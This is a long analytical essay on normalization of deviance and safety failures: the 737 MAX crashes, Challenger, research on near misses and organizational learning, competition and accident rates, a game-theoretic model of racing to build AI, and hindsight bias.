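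Another reason was that nobody had found a violation. An FAA office reviewed how the agency had certified MCAS and concluded in a draft dated 8 February 2019 that Boeing had complied with the rules, although some of the assumptions needed improvement. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, offered a third explanation in December 2019. He told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash, but later acknowledged in writing that it had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. A full investigation would take a year, but the FAA knew enough in November 2018 to conclude that Boeing had to change the design.

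This decision resembles the fourth step of Vaughan's cycle, in which officials formally accept a risk. The FAA had identified the danger, quantified it and let the planes keep flying. The main difference from NASA's acceptance of damaged seals is that Boeing was already working on a repair and the FAA intended to accept the risk only temporarily.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. One of its sensors began giving false readings soon after, and MCAS activated four times. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

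By 12 March, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA said that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other country had supplied data that would justify it. The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials that the two crashed planes had followed similar flight paths. It also told them that wreckage suggested the Ethiopian plane's flaps had been up; MCAS could activate only with the flaps up. The FAA grounded the MAX the same day.

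As on the night before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to stop. The FAA already knew that the MAX had a dangerous defect, that Boeing had not yet fixed it, and that the FAA's own analysts expected the defect to cause more crashes. This weakened the case for waiting for more data, which can be sensible after an unexplained crash because grounding a fleet is expensive and the cause may have nothing to do with the design.

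### Bad pilots and bad maintenance

Many people blamed the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. The mechanic who replaced the crashed plane's sensor supplied photographs of the work, but they turned out to show a different plane. The FAA later shut down the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor. If the captain of the plane's previous flight had reported using the cutoff switches, the crew of flight 610 might have known what to do. The Ethiopian Airlines captain had reportedly not trained in the airline's MAX simulator, and his first officer had only 207 hours on 737s.

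These failures mattered, especially at Lion Air, where better maintenance would probably have prevented the crash. They explain less about the second crash, since the Ethiopian plane had no known technical faults before takeoff. Three of the four pilots had thousands of hours on 737s. Chesley Sullenberger, who had landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, testified that manufacturers should not design planes with "inherent flaws" and expect pilots to compensate for them. Boeing sold the MAX to airlines worldwide, so it had to expect that some sensors would fail and some crews would have only ordinary skill. It had also kept those crews from learning that MCAS existed.

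In its report, the House Transportation Committee blamed the crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It argued that if a plane could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules were flawed. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Yet two of their leaders had made a similar point that summer, saying that the FAA had followed its certification process but had relied on assumptions it now had to reconsider, as quoted in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*. At the end of 2020, Congress passed a law reforming certification.

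### The prosecutions

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors suspended the case against the company. They tried only one person, Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In May 2024, four months after a door plug blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, prosecutors concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, and in 2025 the department made a new deal that required no guilty plea. The judge dismissed the charge that November at the department's request, although he disagreed with its decision (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

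In August 2026 a US jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish UN engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026). Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* notes that this was the third federal jury to consider damages for that crash. Boeing had accepted liability in 2021, so the verdict did not settle what its employees had known. Investors are also suing Boeing for allegedly concealing safety problems. An appeals court has ruled that they did not meet the standard for suing as a class, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

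### Misconduct or normalization?

Vaughan attributed the Challenger launch to mistake rather than misconduct. In Boeing's case, it helps to separate what employees believed about MCAS from what they told others about it.

There is strong evidence that Boeing withheld information to save money. In 2013 it planned to make MCAS, the MAX's new flight-control software, sound like part of an older system, and it later admitted to deceiving the FAA. In December 2017 Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, wrote of his efforts to talk airlines out of simulator training, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$".

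The evidence that anyone at Boeing expected MCAS to cause a crash is much weaker. The engineers who dismissed the warnings in 2016 seem to have thought pilots would cope, and Teal did not know how the system worked. People can hide something they believe is harmless. That does not excuse hiding it, because one reason to tell a regulator is that the manufacturer may be wrong.

Normalization of deviance best describes how Boeing handled the alert that didn't work. Boeing found that its planes did not match the approved design, decided that the fix could wait, and kept delivering them for more than a year without an accident. The term fits MCAS less well. NASA's engineers saw damaged seals after many flights, whereas Boeing had a few bad test results and no known misfire in airline service until the day before the first crash. NASA's engineers also reported the damage to headquarters, while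 Boeing withheld a test result from the people who were supposed to check its work.

Boeing's behavior after the crashes is harder to explain as an honest mistake, because by then everyone involved knew that slow pilot reactions could kill people. In 2020 the FAA ran simulator tests to see how quickly pilots reacted when MCAS failed, a question Boeing's test pilot had raised in 2012. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests.

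## Does surviving a near miss make an organization safer or more careless?

The night before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, another crew had landed the same plane safely after the same fault. Shuttles had returned with scorched seals before Challenger, and a Transocean crew in the North Sea had closed its well in time before Deepwater Horizon. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) calls it "a logically invalid inference" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That is slightly too strong, because a safe flight is some evidence that flying is safe, though usually much weaker evidence than people think.

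### What 24 safe flights could show

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight carries the same independent risk of loss, *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. Statisticians often look for the highest risk that would still produce such a clean record 5 percent of the time:

- (1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117

NASA's record therefore ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 12 percent per flight. This limit is roughly 3/*n* after *n* safe trials, which gives 12.5 percent here. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence.

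NASA's managers nevertheless put the risk at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, contrasted this with the figure of roughly 1 in 100 that he heard from working engineers. The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The flight record could hardly decide between the two estimates:

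| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 78.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The 24 safe flights favor the managers' figure over the engineers', but only by a factor of about 1.3. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely before the first launch should have thought the managers' figure 56 percent likely after the 24th. It would have taken about 300 safe flights, or 33 years at the 1985 pace, to favor the managers' figure by 20 to 1. A single loss is much stronger evidence, because it is 1,000 times as likely if the engineers' figure is right as it is if the managers' figure is right. The shuttle flew 135 missions before NASA retired it in 2011, and lost its crew on two of them, or about one in 68.

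### What the damaged seals added

Other evidence available in 1986 included a count by the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 4 percent. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people, and that with a crew aboard the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman wondered whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

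He also argued that if the real risk was not tiny, flights would show troubles and near failures before NASA lost a shuttle. The O-ring record showed such troubles. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA inspected, seven, or about 30 percent, had damaged field joints. If only damaged joints could destroy a shuttle, a total risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean that about 1 in 30,000 flights with damage ended in disaster. All seven damaged flights returned safely, but by the same method as before, that rules out only a risk above 35 percent for such flights.

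A near miss should therefore raise people's estimate of how often trouble starts and slightly lower their estimate of how often it ends in disaster. Whether they should become more or less worried overall depends on what they expected beforehand. An engineer who had expected damage on every flight, and feared that it would usually be fatal, could reasonably have relaxed a little after seven safe returns. But NASA's design allowed no damage, so the first scorched O-ring should have raised the agency's estimate of the risk.

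Instead, officials took comfort from how much rubber was left. On the cold flight of January 1985, the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in an experiment, and they called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the ring to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge's design has failed even though it is still standing, and the uncracked part of the beam is not a safety factor. He also noted that the formula for predicting erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and others at half.

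### Fine-tuning until something breaks

The calculation from 24 flights assumes that the risk stays constant, but success gives people reasons to make changes that affect it. In *Challenger: Fine-tuning the Odds until Something Breaks* (1988), the organization theorists William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued that after a run of successes, managers and engineers start to see some of the safety margin as waste, so they cut inspections, add weight or tighten the schedule. Each change tests how much margin the system needs, but the result may be unclear until the system fails.

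Starbuck and Milliken describe three beliefs that people may hold about how one success affects the odds of the next. The first is that it makes another success more likely, because it shows that the organization is competent. The second is that it makes another success less likely, because it encourages people to take liberties. The third is that it doesn't affect the odds. If an organization holds the first belief and trims its safety margins as a result, it can make the next success less likely.

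Suppose the risk of losing a launch starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles after every five launches because managers keep trimming safety margins. The chance of getting through 25 launches without a loss is still about 86 percent, yet the 26th is 32 times as dangerous as the first. The clean record is a poor guide to that launch because it comes from earlier, safer ones. Challenger's earlier flights would have been a poor guide to its last launch even without any trimming, because that launch took place at a lower temperature than any before it.

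Feynman found an example of shrinking safety margins in the shuttle's main engines. NASA originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice that long without failing. The agency later applied the rule to separate components, including a fuel pump whose turbine blades kept cracking. Inspectors found the earliest cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA then made 1,375 seconds the limit, although the original rule would have set it at about half that. The inspectors had last seen those blades intact at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks could have formed well before the limit. Some officials also argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke off, and by that definition no engine had failed.

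### Experiments with lucky managers and a Mars rover

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested how people judge near misses. In their first study, reported in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and escaped failure by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed.

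This matters inside an organization because ratings affect who gets promoted and whose methods others copy. If a manager skips a check and no disaster follows, colleagues may conclude that the check was unnecessary. Dillon and Tinsley argue that both the manager and the organization lose a chance to learn when nobody holds the manager to account.

In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive it through dust storms that could damage its wheels. They could look up estimates of the damage, and the students' payoffs depended on how well they did. In one of these experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but gave only some participants a paragraph describing earlier near misses. Those participants were more likely to choose the riskier option.

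Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about near misses felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. They concluded that the result was not explained by participants revising the odds after the rover survived, as a good statistician would. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, offers the related explanation that people neglect the general failure rate because they give too much weight to the details of the case in front of them. On either account, giving staff better statistics may not be enough, because people can know the correct number and still act as if it were lower.

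### "It almost happened" and "it did not happen"

When a hurricane brings down a tree that just misses a house, the owner may conclude that the house can survive hurricanes, or that the next tree may hit it. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first interpretation a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks afterward. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged people to take precautions. The participants had different levels of expertise in such hazards, and the decisions studied were whether to evacuate a home before a hurricane, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season or drill for oil in deep water.

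The same facts can therefore make people more or less careful, depending on who describes them and how. Transocean gave the vulnerable reading of its North Sea near miss when it wrote in an internal presentation that "tested barriers can fail". Mulloy's reading of the nozzle ring that never sealed in April 1985 was closer to the resilient one, because he blamed a weak leak check that technicians could easily change.

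Evidence from real hazards is more mixed. Dillon reports that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of South Carolina in 1996, after people there had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and it missed the state. They looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, but found that the unnecessary evacuation had played only a minor role in people's decisions. By contrast, *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research finding that after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, residents who had escaped serious damage tended to assume that the aftershocks would be mild too.

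The effect may also depend on the kind of decision. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses changed how much insurance people bought and sold when they had to anticipate what others would do, but not how they valued it individually. Unlike Vaughan's study, none of these experiments followed an organization for years. They show that near misses can make individuals bolder within a single session, which supports part of her account. But the engineers she studied also had tests, reviews and colleagues that could have corrected them.

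### Have airlines and railroads learned from small failures?

Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. This pattern doesn't show that near misses make organizations careless, because it leaves out the near misses that led to a repair or to nothing. A fairer test would be to track many companies over time, whether or not they have a disaster.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether US airlines learned from near misses, using data from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown University's summary, *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognized category that was known to have caused accidents before. Otherwise they were likely to miss the lesson. This is encouraging for familiar dangers but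 less so for new ones, where a company would most need the warning.

Madsen and his colleagues use Southwest Airlines flight 1455 as their example of a missed lesson. In March 2000 its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway in Burbank, California. The plane ran off the end, went through a metal blast fence and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had used this kind of "slam dunk" approach before without harm. The researchers call the accident a clear case of normalization of deviance.

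Even a precise count of near misses can be hard to interpret. The same researchers cite a month of surveillance data from four airports. No two aircraft collided on the taxiways that month, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Near-collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near-collisions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Kennedy, New York | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
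| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near misses, and the researchers ask whether this made a collision there more likely or showed that people there were good at keeping aircraft close together without trouble. After adjusting for traffic, Atlanta looks ordinary and Memphis stands out, though based on only five events. Answering the question would require finding out what prevented each collision, because the system worked if a controller or pilot saw the danger and acted, but not if the aircraft missed each other by chance.

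In *Learning From Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier errors had varied causes generally learned more, as measured by later declines in their accident and incident rates. The likely reason is that varied causes forced investigators to look deeper, whereas a run of similar errors made it easy to blame the pilot each time. If that is right, NASA was poorly placed to learn from its seal damage, because the putty seemed to explain it flight after flight.

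*Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) examined what accidents cost large US freight railroads between 1975 and 2001, and compared each railroad's accident rate with its "aspiration level", roughly the rate it considered satisfactory. Railroads close to that level learned mainly from their own experience, while those further away learned less from their own experience and more from other railroads. A company meeting its safety target may therefore have little reason to study another company's near miss, such as the one on the Sedco 711, or even one elsewhere in its own fleet.

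Much of this research is open to a serious statistical objection. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, point out that case studies tend to find that organizations rarely learn from failure, while statistical studies find strong learning. When they applied the usual statistical methods to randomly generated data, which could not contain any learning, they still found strongly significant evidence of it.

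Chance alone can make organizations appear to learn from failure. Suppose each airline in a group had exactly one accident in ten years, at a random time. Every accident happened to an airline with no previous accidents, and no airline had a second. If researchers compare each airline's years before and after its accident, every airline will seem to have learned perfectly from its first failure.

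The judges who gave the paper a prize said the flaw had "shaped an entire literature's conclusions" (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026). How badly it affects a particular study depends on that study's method. The airline finding about varied causes may be less affected than a simple claim that more failures lead to fewer later ones, because it compares kinds of experience as well as amounts. Still, these studies are better evidence of which conditions help companies learn than of how much companies learn.

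### What separates learning from complacency

An organization that can't wait for hundreds of flights has to learn more from each one. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested examining a single event in much more detail, collecting several interpretations of it, and treating near misses and imagined accidents as if they were real accidents. They also warned that a group can come to agree on a wrong interpretation. NASA's engineers had studied the seals in great detail and largely agreed, wrongly, that the erosion was limited.

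To learn from a near miss, an organization must first notice it. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* surveyed 349 hospital nurses and found that only 33 percent correctly recognized a near miss, and about half said they rarely or never reported one. Outsiders can help a company learn from events it overlooks or never sees. In *My Accident or Yours*, a later study of railroads, Dahlin and Baum distinguish four ways to learn from accidents: analyzing one's own, copying how other companies responded to theirs, adopting an outside investigator's recommendations, and following rules that regulators base on patterns across the industry. Only the first can work without information from outside the company.

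Feynman's appendix contains good examples of learning from failure as well as bad ones. By 1986 the shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, only about 36,000 of them on the shuttle's 24 flights and the rest on the ground. They had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 times in the first half of that running time and three times in the second. If the engines had not improved, the chance of so few failures in the second half would have been only about 1 in 100. The engineers had studied the failures on special test rigs and fixed many of the causes. Feynman still expected at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

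Feynman praised the people who checked the flight software even more highly. An independent group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would. It found unexpected errors only about six times in the program's history, and each time the staff investigated how the mistake had arisen. Feynman saw no sign of the gradual lowering of standards he had found elsewhere, though managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because the record was so good.

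The engine engineers and software checkers could find failures safely because most of them happened on the ground. Thiokol had scheduled no further tests when its booster joint first opened under pressure, so much of the later evidence came from flights with people on board. Ground testing was not enough by itself, as the cracked turbine blades show. Engineers investigated why the blades cracked, then changed their shape, treated the surface and added insulation, and no more cracks had appeared by the time Feynman wrote. But NASA also asked how long it could keep using blades that might crack, and the number it got allowed it to go on flying.

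The case for improving a technology through repeated use depends on asking the first kind of question and on failures being small enough to survive and common enough to study. If the feared failure is rare and catastrophic, repeated use reveals little about it directly. Ten releases without a disaster show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the risk is below about 26 percent per release, and even that assumes the tenth release is no more dangerous than the first.

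## Does competition make companies less safe?

Boeing developed the 737 MAX because it was losing customers to Airbus, and BP was far over budget when it finished the Macondo well. NASA was under schedule pressure before Challenger, although it was a government agency and no other American organization flew astronauts. These cases can't show how much pressure raises the risk of an accident. Researchers have tried to estimate this by comparing many companies, with and without accidents, but most measured financial pressure, which can come from a recession or a bad investment as well as from a rival.

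### Airline profits and accidents

The economist Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared accidents at 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modeled the number of accidents an airline should expect in a year as:

expected accidents = departures × exp(*b* × operating margin + other factors)

Operating margin is profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue. Rose used the previous year's figure because a crash can cut profits. The other factors included the length of flights, the airline's experience and the year. She estimated *b* at −0.969, and the negative sign means that more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher would have about 7.4 percent fewer accidents (0.969 × 0.076), or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

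Accidents are so rare that this estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 percent fewer accidents to slightly more. But the link between profits and safety grew stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it probably doesn't just reflect good managers delivering both. It seemed strongest among smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear link. Rose suggests regulators may constrain the largest airlines more tightly, or those airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year.

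Rose's data also allow a rough test of competition, because the US government deregulated the airlines in 1978. She found no rise in accident risk afterward. With more years of data, Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found that accidents per departure were rising. Longer flights could explain part of that rise, since they carry more risk per departure. In Rose's data, an extra 350 miles was associated with 28 percent more accidents.

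Madsen (2013), in *Perils and profits*, studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to his university, BYU, accidents were most likely at airlines performing very close to their profit targets. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline's results were above or below its target. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously cuts safety to meet a target, but people take risks to reach a goal, sometimes without realizing it. The 915 accidents he analyzed ranged from fatal crashes to a plane struck by a baggage cart, so the result may not hold for catastrophes.

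Rose's equation predicts more accidents for an airline having a terrible year financially, while Madsen's results imply fewer. Researchers have good reason to think that finances affect safety, but they haven't settled which companies are most at risk.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Investors can punish a company for narrowly missing a forecast. eBay's share price fell 22 percent after its profit per share for one quarter of 2004 came in a cent below analysts' forecasts. Many companies that exactly meet or barely beat the forecast therefore probably strained to do so.

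Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used US government records of workplace injuries to compare companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts with other companies. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), they put the injury rate about 12 percent higher at companies that met or just beat forecasts. Among these companies, injuries were more common where employees produced more and where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and oversight.

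The comparison is observational, and a busy year could raise both profits and injuries without any pressure from investors. Another limitation is that the study covers personal safety, which can be a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, as the Deepwater Horizon's good injury record showed.

### Inspection stations with rivals two blocks away

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) measured competition by counting rivals. They analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 inspection stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations had to compete in other ways, and most drivers wanted their cars to pass. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and many stations made most of their money from repairs.

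Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 93 percent of cars passed anyway, one more rival would let through about 1 in 100 of the cars that should have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition accounted for at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the leniency, because station owners don't choose locations at random, but several comparisons make it likely. Nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles. Rivals also made little difference for cars from 2001 onward, whose tests were harder to manipulate, or for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. New stations, which had few loyal customers, responded to rivals much more strongly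 than established ones did.

Carmakers seem to behave similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked stronger competition to more cheating on emissions. In both industries, most of the harm fell on people who breathed the exhaust but had no part in the sale.

### When markets reward safety

Airline passengers have more reason to care, because they are on the plane. Rose points out that insurers can charge a dangerous airline higher premiums, employees can demand higher wages, and passengers can refuse to pay as much. Competition strengthens this last penalty by giving passengers another airline to choose. But insurers, employees and passengers can only respond this way if they know how safe the airline is. Lion Air's pilots had never heard of MCAS, so its passengers were unlikely to know enough to avoid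 planes that had it.

Caskey and Ozel found some evidence that such penalties work. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionized industries and in states where injuries raised the cost of workers' compensation more. It was also weaker at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

Financial weakness can make a company respond more strongly to an accident. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, among airlines with better-than-average safety records, low-profit ones increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent after accidents that destroyed a plane, compared with 29 percent for high-profit ones. The low-profit airlines also tended to buy models they considered more reliable. The researchers attribute this response to the risk that another accident could threaten a weak airline's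 survival. Senior managers make these decisions knowing the danger, whereas small savings on maintenance or training happen lower in the company and attract less attention. However, replacing planes doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, and these airlines acted only after a crash.

Removing commercial competition doesn't make an organization safe either. NASA set itself a flight schedule that it struggled to keep, and it had no insurer to raise its premiums. In 1979 a laboratory in the Soviet biological weapons program released anthrax over the city of Sverdlovsk, killing dozens of people. The program had no commercial rivals, but it was competing militarily with the United States. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023) that Soviet biologists cited the fear of America catching up as a reason to favor performance over safety.

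### A model of a technology race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to study teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Their model could describe any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down.
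4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means ability matters more than cutting corners.

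Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added a risk *ε* of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

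More teams means less safety, because a team that will probably lose has less to lose by gambling.

When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the most risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows. With *μ* set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
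|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk here. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowing more about the teams' capabilities raises it too. But adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If *μ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others. Publishing every team's capability can also be safer than letting each team know only its own, if enmity and *μ* are both low.

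These results depend on the strong assumptions that the slightest lead guarantees victory, every gain in safety slows a team down, and no regulator or agreement restrains the teams. The model also leaves out liability, since a disaster harms the team that caused it no more than it harms anyone else. If that team also paid a penalty as large as the prize, the same balancing of gain and loss would raise safety from 0.4 to 0.9 and cut the risk from 60 to 10 percent for five teams with no information, *μ* of 2 and enmity of 1. But a penalty deters only a team that expects to be able to pay it, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt any company.

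Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a race between two states. In their model, the chance of winning depends on the size of the lead and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 99 percent chance if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting improves the odds of winning more. Publishing both sides' capabilities is riskier than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it tends to help, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. Ignorance can also drive a race. During the race for the atomic bomb, American officials didn't know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

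Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deciding when to use a risky technology, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the state that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if that state is not very capable, it holds off using the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

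### What competition has to be combined with

The New York inspection stations offer the best evidence. A station had the same rivals when it tested a 1999 car as when it tested a 2003 one, but competition made stations more lenient only on the older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate. Competition gave stations a motive to cheat, and that motive affected their results where the checks were weak.

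The effect of competition also depends on what customers want and what they can see. Competing for passengers can make airlines safer if passengers can tell a safe airline from a dangerous one, but vehicle inspections get worse when stations compete for drivers who want a pass. Companies have a stronger motive to cut corners when someone else will bear most of the harm, and when a small saving could decide whether they meet a target or stay ahead of a rival.

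When Boeing developed the MAX, airlines wanted to avoid simulator training, and neither they nor their passengers knew enough about MCAS to object to it. Boeing's own employees did some of the FAA's checking, and the Justice Department did not penalize the company until after both crashes.

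## Can this pattern be recognized before a disaster?

Investigators examined Challenger, the Macondo well and the 737 MAX in such detail because people died. Programs that go well don't get the same scrutiny. Any large engineering organization has open anomalies, waived requirements and worried engineers, so finding these after an accident does not show that they could have been used to predict it. If every program that ended in disaster had worried engineers, but so did nine out of ten programs that didn't, hearing from a worried engineer should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

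*Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on patient safety, calls it a "seemingly universal truth" that people identify early warning signals after major accidents. This could mean that disasters always have warning signs, or that anyone who searches hard enough afterward will find some. In hindsight, Ed Pierson's emails about the 737 factory look like a prediction of the crashes, but investigators did not link the problems he described to either one. Few people outside Boeing would have heard of him if the MAX had flown safely.

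### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

Even with a fair sample of organizations, hindsight bias would remain a problem. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it for his doctorate. He recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him. The book described how people blamed the Navy's commander for missing signals that had been hard to distinguish from noise before the attack.

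In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with a sentence added that said how the war had ended, and each group got a different ending. These four groups estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

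| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The last column adds up to 171 percent, although only one of the outcomes could happen. Every group thought the ending it had been given had been more likely, including the three groups that Fischhoff had given a false one. He made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the estimate rose every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

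Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the importance of a remark that British officers had learned caution only after serious setbacks. On a seven-point scale, those who thought the British had won gave it an average of 5.78, compared with 4.28 among those who knew no outcome. Knowing about the Challenger disaster can likewise make a memo about O-rings stand out from hundreds of others.

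Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. Students' estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and 8.7 points too high when he asked them to guess what uninformed students had said. An accident investigator who tries to judge people only by what they knew at the time faces much the same task.

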